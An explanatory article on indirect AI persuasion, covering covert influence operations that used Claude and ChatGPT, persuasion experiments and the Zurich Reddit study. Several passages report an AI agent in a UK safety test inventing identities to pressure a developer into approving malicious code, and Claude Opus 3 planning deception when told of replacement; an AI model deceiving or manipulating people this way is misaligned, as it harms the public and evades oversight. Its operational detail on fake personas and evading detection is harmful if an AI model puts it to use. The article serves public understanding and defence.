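# How an AI with internet access could shape public opinion through articles, posts and news

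## What indirect persuasion by an AI is

Indirect persuasion by an AI means changing people's opinions through material that an AI system writes and publishes, without the system conversing with them. The material can be a news article, a post or comment on social media, a letter to an official, or a web page that another AI system reads and summarises for its users. Persuasion here means influence through communication rather than force, whether by rational argument, emotional appeal or appeal to authority (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). An accurate AI-written article that changes a reader's mind counts as much as a forged one. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works without the person's full awareness or understanding, and researchers disagree about where it begins.

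Most research on AI persuasion is about chatbots talking with their own users. Those users have chosen to consult the AI, know that a machine is answering, and can push back or ask for a source. Someone who comes across an AI-written article in a news feed did not choose to consult an AI, usually does not know that one wrote the article, and cannot question it. The byline may name a person who does not exist.

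An AI is less persuasive when it can't converse with its audience. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their agreement with statements on British political issues before and after either talking with a language model or reading a 200-word persuasive message from one. Conversation moved opinion 2.94 percentage points further than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). Those ratios imply that the message alone still moved opinion by about seven points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with people who had proven persuasive skill or long professional experience and found the AI more persuasive, but again in dialogue. None of these results applies directly to articles. However, a single published text can reach any number of readers, including those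 who would never open a chatbot to talk politics.

Knowing that an AI wrote a text may help readers less than one would expect. Bengio and colleagues report that labeling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. Readers are also at a disadvantage when they don't know who is behind a text and why, and these labels don't provide that information.

### The basic terms

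A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes and answers in ordinary language. It can write a letter to a local paper opposing a new bypass in seconds, then twenty more in different voices. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a social media account, to carry out many steps towards a goal. A model without tools only returns the letter to whoever asked for it, while an agent could look up the paper's address, send the letter, check whether it appeared and try a second paper. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of such agents that coordinate among themselves, join online communities and create a false impression of agreement, though they add that the impact is not settled.

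An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion that hides who runs it or how its parts coordinate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an example: someone creates a hundred accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and uses them all to push the same political view over a week. The concealment makes this an influence operation, whether or not the posts are false. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) also leaves the truth of the message out of its definition.

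A fake persona is an invented person with a name, profile and history, whom an operator uses to publish or comment. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, ran a news site called the Inside Syria Media Center, where several of the journalists were fake personas. Sympathetic publications reprinted their articles without knowing about the scheme. It failed after the personas began to plagiarise each other and an editor asked about it, got an odd reply and started to investigate.

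Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. In 1993 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, working for the tobacco company Philip Morris, created the National Smokers Alliance, which looked like a grassroots movement against anti-smoking laws. The alliance had to recruit actual members, but an operator with a language model can write the opinions of made-up ones.

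### Where the aim comes from

In the simplest case, a person sets the aim and uses the AI as a tool. Anthropic traced one such operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 invented news sites under made-up journalists' names, and more than 250 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter) amplified the stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It promoted whichever side was paying and sometimes rewrote one story with opposite slants for different audiences.

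An AI agent can also decide on its own to influence people because that helps it finish an unrelated task its operator gave it. In July 2026, an agent that was solving a cybersecurity challenge for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* likens the episode to a "smear campaign" that an AI system ran against an open-source developer.

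An AI might also try to persuade people in pursuit of an aim that no person gave it. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, and Bengio and colleagues list manipulation among the ways AI systems could evade oversight if people lost control of them. An indirect version might be an AI that publishes articles against a law that would restrict it. The closest example Bengio and colleagues give is a staged test, in which researchers told Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and then showed it messages suggesting that it would soon be replaced. When asked about a copy of itself on another server, the model planned in its written reasoning to be vague and change the subject. The test doesn't show an AI publishing articles for its own reasons, because the researchers supplied the goal and the deception took place in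 conversation.

A campaign of that sort might look just like the work of an agent only trying to complete its assignment. The difference would show if the operator withdrew the assignment, because an agent campaigning only to complete it would then have no reason to continue.

Opinion can also shift without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a slanted AI. Their own views moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them noticed the slant. The experimenters introduced the slant deliberately, but outside the laboratory it could come from whatever text a developer happened to train on. The persuasion in the experiment was still fairly direct, because the participants were using the AI themselves. It becomes indirect when people publish what they have written this way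 and others read it.

Who would have to act depends on which of these is happening. A provider can ban a customer who runs fake news sites. If an agent starts deceiving people on its own, its developer has to correct it in training, or its operator has to monitor it closely enough to step in. With an unintended tilt, there is no account to ban, and possibly no one has noticed the problem.

### What researchers expected in 2023

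Research on online influence operations grew quickly after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, and Meta and Twitter later removed well over a hundred operations from dozens of countries. Language models became fluent over the same years. Goldstein and colleagues show the change with two machine-written continuations of the phrase "The meaning of life is". The 2011 continuation is incoherent, with phrases like "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", while the 2020 one is a passable piece of popular philosophy.

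"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" grew out of a workshop of 30 specialists held in October 2021 by OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report groups its expectations under actors, behaviour and content, a scheme already familiar in disinformation research.

They expected cheaper text to tempt more actors into running operations and to give an advantage to firms that run them for hire, such as the French agency. They thought behaviour would change mostly in scale. Campaigns would grow, and it would become cheaper to test messages on one platform before spreading them to others. Operators could also use tactics that were too expensive with human staff, such as writing an original article for every type of reader or chatting live with people one-to-one. Models would improve the content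 written by propagandists who did not know their targets' language or culture. Operations would also become harder to find, since investigators had often caught networks because their accounts kept pasting the same text, and models would make that repetition unnecessary.

The argument about cost rests on a short calculation. A human team pays for writing time. A team with a language model pays mostly for reading time, because somebody has to go through the drafts and throw out the bad ones. Suppose a person can write *p* posts an hour or review *r* of them, and a share *f* of the model's drafts is good enough to use. If running the model costs next to nothing, using it saves money whenever

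*r / p* > 1 / *f*

If *f* is 20%, the reviewer has to review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Goldstein and colleagues thought this condition was easy to meet even in 2022, when models could not write more than about 1,500 words at a time. As drafts improve and *f* approaches 1, the reviewer only has to read a post faster than they could write one, which is nearly always possible.

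The paper describes its scenarios as possible, not inevitable. The calculation covers the cost of producing text but not the cost of getting anyone to read it.

### From a text to a decision

An AI-written text changes what people do only if six things happen. The AI has to write it, and someone (or the AI itself) has to publish it. People then have to see it, believe it and remember it, and it has to affect a decision. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats the campaigns' effect on public opinion as an open question. Quantity and quality mainly concern the early steps.

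Losses at each step between reading an article and acting on it multiply. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people see an article and it shifts opinion among them by five percentage points, or 500 people. If a fifth of that shift survives for a month, 100 people are still persuaded, and if one in ten of them acts on it, 10 people act. Better writing would raise the five points somewhat, while a hundred times as many readers would lead 1,000 people to act, if everything else stayed equal.

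An attempt to write persuasive material with AI can fail because the model refuses or the provider closes the account. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would move against them. Claude refused this request, the most dangerous one, and the operator switched to quoting anonymous sources. The operation kept using Claude until Anthropic removed the account. Providers have no such control over models that anyone can download and run privately.

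To publish, an operator needs an account, a website or a willing outlet. Platforms can demand proof that a person is behind an account, and editors can reject a submission or look into its author, as one did with the Inside Syria Media Center.

Many campaigns seem to reach few people. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting text in front of people often costs more than producing it. Anthropic found that most of the content from the operations it disrupted drew little or no authentic engagement, including most of what it identified from the French network. This is partly because Anthropic cut off several operations before they could build an audience. The material reached its largest real audiences when state media carried it on radio and television. Exposure is also very uneven. Goldstein and colleagues cite research on the 2016 US election in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for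 80% of the exposure to fake news.

A reader who does see the text may reject it. People resist messages that strongly contradict what they already think, and poor arguments persuade them less. Any one source also has less influence on someone who hears several competing views. But some operations can succeed without being believed. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) says that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. It discusses work at Clemson University that followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. An operator who wants to crowd out an unwelcome subject gains from such a story even if most readers doubt it. People who learn that an operation exists may also start to distrust genuine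 sources, whether or not they believed the operation's message.

A belief can fade as people forget the text or hear the other side, but it can also last a long time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans believed it. We can't tell from that figure how many of them believed it because of the Soviet campaign, since other sources could have spread the claim in the twenty years between.

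Even a lasting change of opinion may not change a reader's behaviour, because the reader may not vote or may care more about another issue. Occasionally the effect on behaviour is easy to see. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, used Facebook to organise both protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither side would have turned out without the agency. Effects on votes are much harder to trace, because many things influence votes at once. Researchers usually count clicks and shares instead, which Goldstein and colleagues consider an inadequate measure of influence.

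## How persuasive a single AI-written text is

Since 2021, researchers have run a series of experiments to test whether AI-written texts change people's minds, which counts of clicks and shares don't measure directly.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit people online and randomly split them into two groups. One group reads the persuasive text, while the control group reads something unrelated or nothing. Everyone then answers the same question. Because the split was random, the two groups should have started with similar opinions, so a clear difference between their answers, called the persuasion effect, comes from the text.

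Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a new bypass from 0 to 100. The 500 who read a page about the history of skiing give it 50 on average, and the 500 who read an AI-written letter in favour of the bypass give it 55. The effect is five percentage points, but luck could account for part of it. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference is

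30 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 1.9 points

The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so between about 1 and 9 points. The letter worked, but this experiment can't show whether it worked better than a human's letter that scored 54. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 14,000 people per group, or fewer if the researchers also asked people's opinions before they read the letter.

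Some studies report the average shift on a scale, as here, and others report how many more people agree with a statement. The two measures can give very different impressions. An average shift of five points could mean everyone moved a little or a tenth of readers moved 50 points.

### AI-written texts against human ones

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six real articles by covert campaigns that probably had links to Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a sentence or two containing each article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and asked it to write new versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Among people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5%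 of those who read GPT-3's version.

An effect of 19 points from such an old model is less alarming than it sounds, because it measures the change in the share of readers who agreed with a claim. Many of the claims were obscure, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, so most readers probably had no settled opinion to change.

Effects are much smaller on policies that people already argue about. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in late 2022 using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The AI messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a 0–100 scale and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. In the third experiment, which covered four other policies, including a carbon tax, support rose by 3.2 points. Messages written by ordinary members of the public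 did about as well on smoking (3.4) and guns (2.4). In the gun experiment, 94% of the people who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Telling them the truth might not have weakened the effect, since labels made no such difference in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). The AI messages also moved people more if they already leaned towards the policy, so part of the effect was to strengthen existing views.

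Being as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public is a fairly low standard. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. It reported that the AI was no more persuasive overall, although it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

An operator can also choose which drafts to publish. Two of GPT-3's 18 propaganda articles failed to make the intended point, and dropping them raised agreement to 45.6%. With better prompts and only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. But Goldstein and colleagues used the survey answers themselves to identify the best articles, so a propagandist would have to test drafts on readers first. Selecting articles this way also favours those that scored well by chance. When Bai and colleagues had people choose from five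 AI messages without seeing any results, the gain over unselected messages was only about 0.9 points and could have been due to chance.

### Whether better models write more persuasive texts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models are more persuasive. They collected 720 messages of roughly 200 words from 24 models, on ten US policy issues, and showed them to part of a sample of 25,982 US adults in spring 2024. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size) to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best at the time. The estimated effect of a message from a model with *N* billion parameters was

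effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(*N* / 37.9)

A model of average size, with 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77 points. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.26 × ln 10, or about 2.9 points, whether it grows from one billion parameters to ten or from 100 billion to a trillion. Each further point therefore requires adding more parameters than the last. A different curve fitted the data somewhat better and flattens sooner. On that curve, a model a hundred times larger than the assumed size of the largest ones gains only 1.25 points. One model with seven billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and no model significantly beat the human-written messages, which an earlier study had shown to be persuasive.

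Small models seem to be less persuasive mostly because they make basic mistakes, such as drifting off topic or arguing for the wrong side. Once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was legible, on topic and on the right side, model size no longer predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores on all three, so they couldn't become more persuasive by improving on them. The adjustment doesn't prove that these mistakes explain the difference, since something else that improves with size could be responsible.

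Size is only one way models improve, and training may matter more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness in conversation between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed were the same size. They also raised a small open model's effect from about six points to nine by having it draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Anyone with modest computing resources could do something similar.

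More recent evidence suggests AI is slightly more persuasive than ordinary writers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked people in the UK to write a paragraph about a political opinion, then had a 2025 model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) write one for them, which they could edit. In June 2026 they showed the paragraphs to 7,996 new readers without saying who wrote them. The AI paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the human ones. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and there was no significant advantage where it had changed this little. Some of the 2.87 points may reflect poor human paragraphs rather than unusually good AI ones, because the AI changed impressions most when the person's own writing was weak.

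AI also outperformed humans in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), where GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote social media posts asking for donations. Some of the humans had a background in behavioural science, and others earned more if their posts raised more money.

Most tests of newer models use conversations rather than single texts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for example, includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. An article by a current model may therefore be more persuasive than the figures here suggest, but gains in persuasiveness are flattening, so a large improvement is unlikely unless someone trains a model specifically to persuade. For now, a short AI-written text on a contested policy seems to move attentive readers by roughly two to seven points, about as much as a competent human-written text does.

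### A text compared with a conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9 points, roughly three points less than conversations with the same models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute. A message therefore had two thirds of the effect in perhaps a ninth of the time.

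Other studies have found no clear advantage for conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US studies in which interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people in which chatbot persuasion worked no better than human persuasion. The *Levers* experiments were far larger, with 76,977 participants in total, and smaller studies can easily miss a difference of three points. Conversation probably does have an advantage, at least among people willing to converse.

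A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. There is less evidence about how long a text's effect lasts. If it faded at the same rate, the 6.1-point effect of GPT-4o's text would shrink to between 2.2 and 2.6 points after a month. It could also fade faster, because reading takes less effort than arguing for nine minutes. After a week, OpenAI found essentially no effect from recorded audio clips in GPT-4o's voice, which like articles allow no reply, and almost none from voice conversations. This test therefore doesn't show that one-way messages fade faster.

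### Why facts persuade, and what happens to accuracy

In the *Levers* experiments, the researchers gave models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the other person's values, did worse than having no strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions.

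A new fact can give people a reason they hadn't considered, and few will check it. But models become less accurate when they supply more facts. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A likely explanation is that the model runs out of relevant facts it can reproduce reliably and adds others that are less reliable or made up.

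The false claims seem to be a by-product of trying to say a lot, not what persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that when researchers told one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive either.

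This evidence comes from conversations, but facts probably help in articles too. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the AI messages that persuaded people tended to be those that seemed to contain more facts and logical reasoning. Readers in a study by Röttger and colleagues rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points higher for informativeness on a 100-point scale. A long article can hold dozens of claims, while a 200-word message has room for only a few. Publishers who care about accuracy can avoid the loss of accuracy by checking an article before it goes out, which nobody can do in a live chat.

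### Tailoring a text to its reader

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern microtargeting, which means tailoring a text to each reader using what the writer knows about them. There is some evidence that it works. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that messages that fit a person's personality or values can outperform generic ones. EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion* describes an experiment at the Swiss university in which 820 people took part in debates, some against a model that knew details such as their age, education and political affiliation. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) recounts that people who debated the informed model changed their attitudes more than people who debated humans, and that the model's advantage shrank when it lacked those details.

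Studies of political messages have mostly found less benefit from tailoring them to individuals. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 personal data to write a message for each participant in real time. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of tailoring, including training a model on personal data, added more than one point.

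The larger political studies are the better guide for this subject, and they suggest that tailoring helps a little. Tailoring to personality might work better than tailoring to demographics, and tailoring might help more in advertising or health than in politics. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists such differences between fields as an open question, because most studies of AI persuasion have used generic messages. An operator who publishes articles would also need data on each reader and a way to show each one a different version, which may not be worth the effort for a gain of half a point.

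### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how a program randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalised replies also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, drawn from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the AI wrote 16 drafts and an AI judge chose one, which was posted from an account that appeared to belong to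 a person. The researchers said they reviewed every comment for harmful content.

Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, those from the specially trained model 9% and human replies 3%. The team calculated that its personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's users, and it reported that nobody on the forum had said they suspected AI wrote the comments.

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Their post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), says that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the 1,532 comments the moderators released claimed some personal, professional or social identity. The people being tested had not consented, and the forum bans undisclosed AI. The moderators also objected that the team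 had switched from the values-based arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without first consulting the ethics commission.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and issued formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting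 on people who had not consented. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and declined to oppose publication. The team dropped the study after the backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply fairly trustworthy. Using personal details raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, which fits the survey evidence on tailoring. The comparison with humans is much weaker, because human commenters chose which posts to answer and presumably few of them wrote 16 drafts. The team also had to discard posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the original 1,061, and the people who deleted their posts may have reacted differently.

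The invented identities also make the result harder to interpret. If a supposed survivor describes what happened to them, readers will reasonably treat it as evidence. They may therefore have awarded some deltas because of the lie, which a human could also have told. The released comments can't settle this because they don't show which kind of reply each one was. Deltas are also awarded publicly, on a forum where people go to have their views challenged, and nobody checked whether the changes of mind lasted. The accounts rarely commented more than once in a discussion, so the experiment does show that a single AI comment can get unpaid people to say they have changed their minds, but not that AI is six times as persuasive as a person.

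### From the survey to everyday reading

Survey participants read the text because they are paid to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) required participants to spend at least 30 seconds on the page. Goldstein and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished the survey in under three minutes. Someone scrolling through a news feed might give the same article two seconds. The surveys measure the effect on people who actually read a text, so the average effect on everyone who is shown it must be smaller.

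Participants also usually hear only one side. During a real campaign, an article in favour of a carbon tax competes with articles against it and with the influence of friends and party loyalties. Bai and colleagues note that political campaigns' attempts to persuade people typically have little or no effect. Participants give their opinion within minutes, while the argument is fresh, and some may guess which answer the researchers want.

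These experiments may also understate a campaign's effect, because they mostly measure one reading of one text, while a campaign could show someone the same story many times in different words. How much this repetition adds depends on how effects build up and fade.

A changed survey answer may not lead to action either. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which an AI's conversational style affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change whether they donated. Evidence on behaviour is only starting to appear. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults and had AI models try to persuade them to sign a real petition with their name and email address, or to give money to the organisation behind it. The effects were sizeable, but they came from conversations rather than single texts. In the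 donation experiments with written posts, people decided what to do with a ten-cent bonus. Signing a petition or giving away ten cents takes a few clicks during a study, which is much easier than going out to vote.

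## How planted articles reach readers

In May 2024, after OpenAI had shut down several covert operations that were using its models, Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for the company, said that the operators' main problem was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). AI let them produce more text and translate it better, he said, but they still needed a credible way to put it in front of people.

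Operators have tried to reach readers by building their own news sites, getting real outlets to publish articles by invented authors, and working through media that a state already controls.

### Invented news sites

An operator who owns a site can publish planted articles there without anyone's permission. LKM Company, the French agency whose network Anthropic calls GTG-54002, registered its domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran about 70 sites on shared servers. The agency gave Claude other people's real news stories and had it rewrite them to a set length and format, with three or four links to other pages on the same site. Claude also wrote some articles from scratch.

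The agency had Claude give one story opposite slants, add a political angle to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated parts of the world, leaving out their original context. The results looked like the work of 70 local newsrooms, each with its own reporters and X account.

The network published 8,913 articles, an average of about 127 per site. Of these, 318 (less than 4%) concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), and they typically supported its government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Even so, the network's DRC page became its most shared. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between the two countries, though it could not confirm who they were. The other articles may have served other customers or made the sites look like ordinary newspapers.

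Planting articles on a new site usually fails because the site has no readers. LKM designed its articles to rise in search rankings, which could also bring them to chatbots that search the web. Fake accounts also posted links to them. Anthropic still found no evidence that the material had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six according to how far an operation has spread. Because Anthropic intervened early, we can't tell whether search engines would eventually have sent the sites real readers.

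The method can also fail because one operator runs many supposed newsrooms. On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published almost identical articles about the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, changing only the tone to suit each region. Real newspapers also run near-identical stories at the same time when they take them from a news agency, but they usually credit the agency. Investigators then used the shared servers to connect the sites to a single operator. LKM could have asked Claude for articles with nothing in common, but the timing and the servers would still have linked the sites.

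Other invented outlets have borrowed from real ones to look established. Malaysia Pulse, a news site that Anthropic traced to an Istanbul technology company selling election manipulation, copied genuine Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published it under made-up names. The wider operation also stayed at Category Two. OpenAI (2025) described promotional articles that listed an invented outlet, Newstop Africa, alongside legitimate news organisations, probably to make it seem credible.

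### Real outlets and invented authors

An established outlet already has readers, so the operator has to persuade an editor instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers Bogus Bylines, the company's name for an Iranian operation that did this. In the routine that Mina (2026) describes in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, the operators gave ChatGPT a draft article in English and asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT then wrote a covering email to the editor.

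The articles appeared under the names of seven invented journalists, most of them supposedly American. Several had social media profiles, and ChatGPT wrote a professional biography for one. An editor who searched for one of these names might find earlier articles, a biography and matching social media accounts.

OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The first appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, and they became more frequent after war broke out between the US and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Only a fraction of an outlet's followers will see any one article. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in one outlet, the UK-based Middle East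 Monitor, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

"Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer, warned readers of the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida, about the consequences of the war. According to Mina, who draws on reporting by the Washington Post, the publisher received the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. He thought it suited his readers and did not check who Hoskins was, because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice did not know that Hoskins was invented either. Any other paper that relied on PeaceVoice in the same way would have been equally vulnerable.

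PeaceVoice has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. That may not solve the problem, because the column would have been just as deceptive if a person in Iran had written every word.

Checking the author would have been fairly easy. X showed that Hoskins's account connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram showed that his account there was based in Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Another of the names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March 2026 in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The operation nevertheless kept placing articles until October. A weekly paper with a handful of staff is unlikely to investigate every contributor and may never hear about a name that Meta has exposed.

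The total includes some placements that did not require deceiving an editor. One of the invented authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. Someone who follows a link to such a post may mistake it for a staff article.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments about the war, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category Two and the articles Category Four, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators and the AI model were the same, so much of the difference probably came from where the text appeared.

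The GRU's invented journalists got articles into real publications before language models could write a usable one, so this method doesn't require AI. But AI has made it easier for people writing in a foreign language. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation like this one would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

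### False think tanks and a staged event

A think tank can offer editors apparent expertise that an unknown freelancer can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that Russian operators were promoting the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website, registered in February 2025, listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among those experts.

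OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science, who shares a first name with one of the real authors. The institute placed its own material among the copied scholarship, including reports attacking France, Germany and the European Union and a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that sent people to the site, and it wrote none of these articles.

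Few people seem to have visited the site. The posts typically had low view counts and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, although the operation's channels on the messaging service Telegram generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the whole campaign at the lower end of Category Three. A false institute built from copied work is also easy to expose, because the real authors can recognise their papers. The site's wording also exposed it. It called Germany's three-party "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that an English or German writer would be unlikely to choose.

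Another Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran a more convincing think tank called the Social Research Center, which said it studied relations between India and Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators used an invented woman, Mia Clark, to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI concluded that the employees did not know they were working for Russians. Someone looking for plagiarism or machine-written text would have found little, since much of the work was honest. The operators presumably wanted a respectable organisation to use for other purposes later. Paying people to do research costs more than copying articles, and AI does little to reduce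 that cost.

Dark Clark's widest success began with an email. Its operators said they wrote to schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. Dark Clark was the first operation disrupted by OpenAI that the company rated Category Five.

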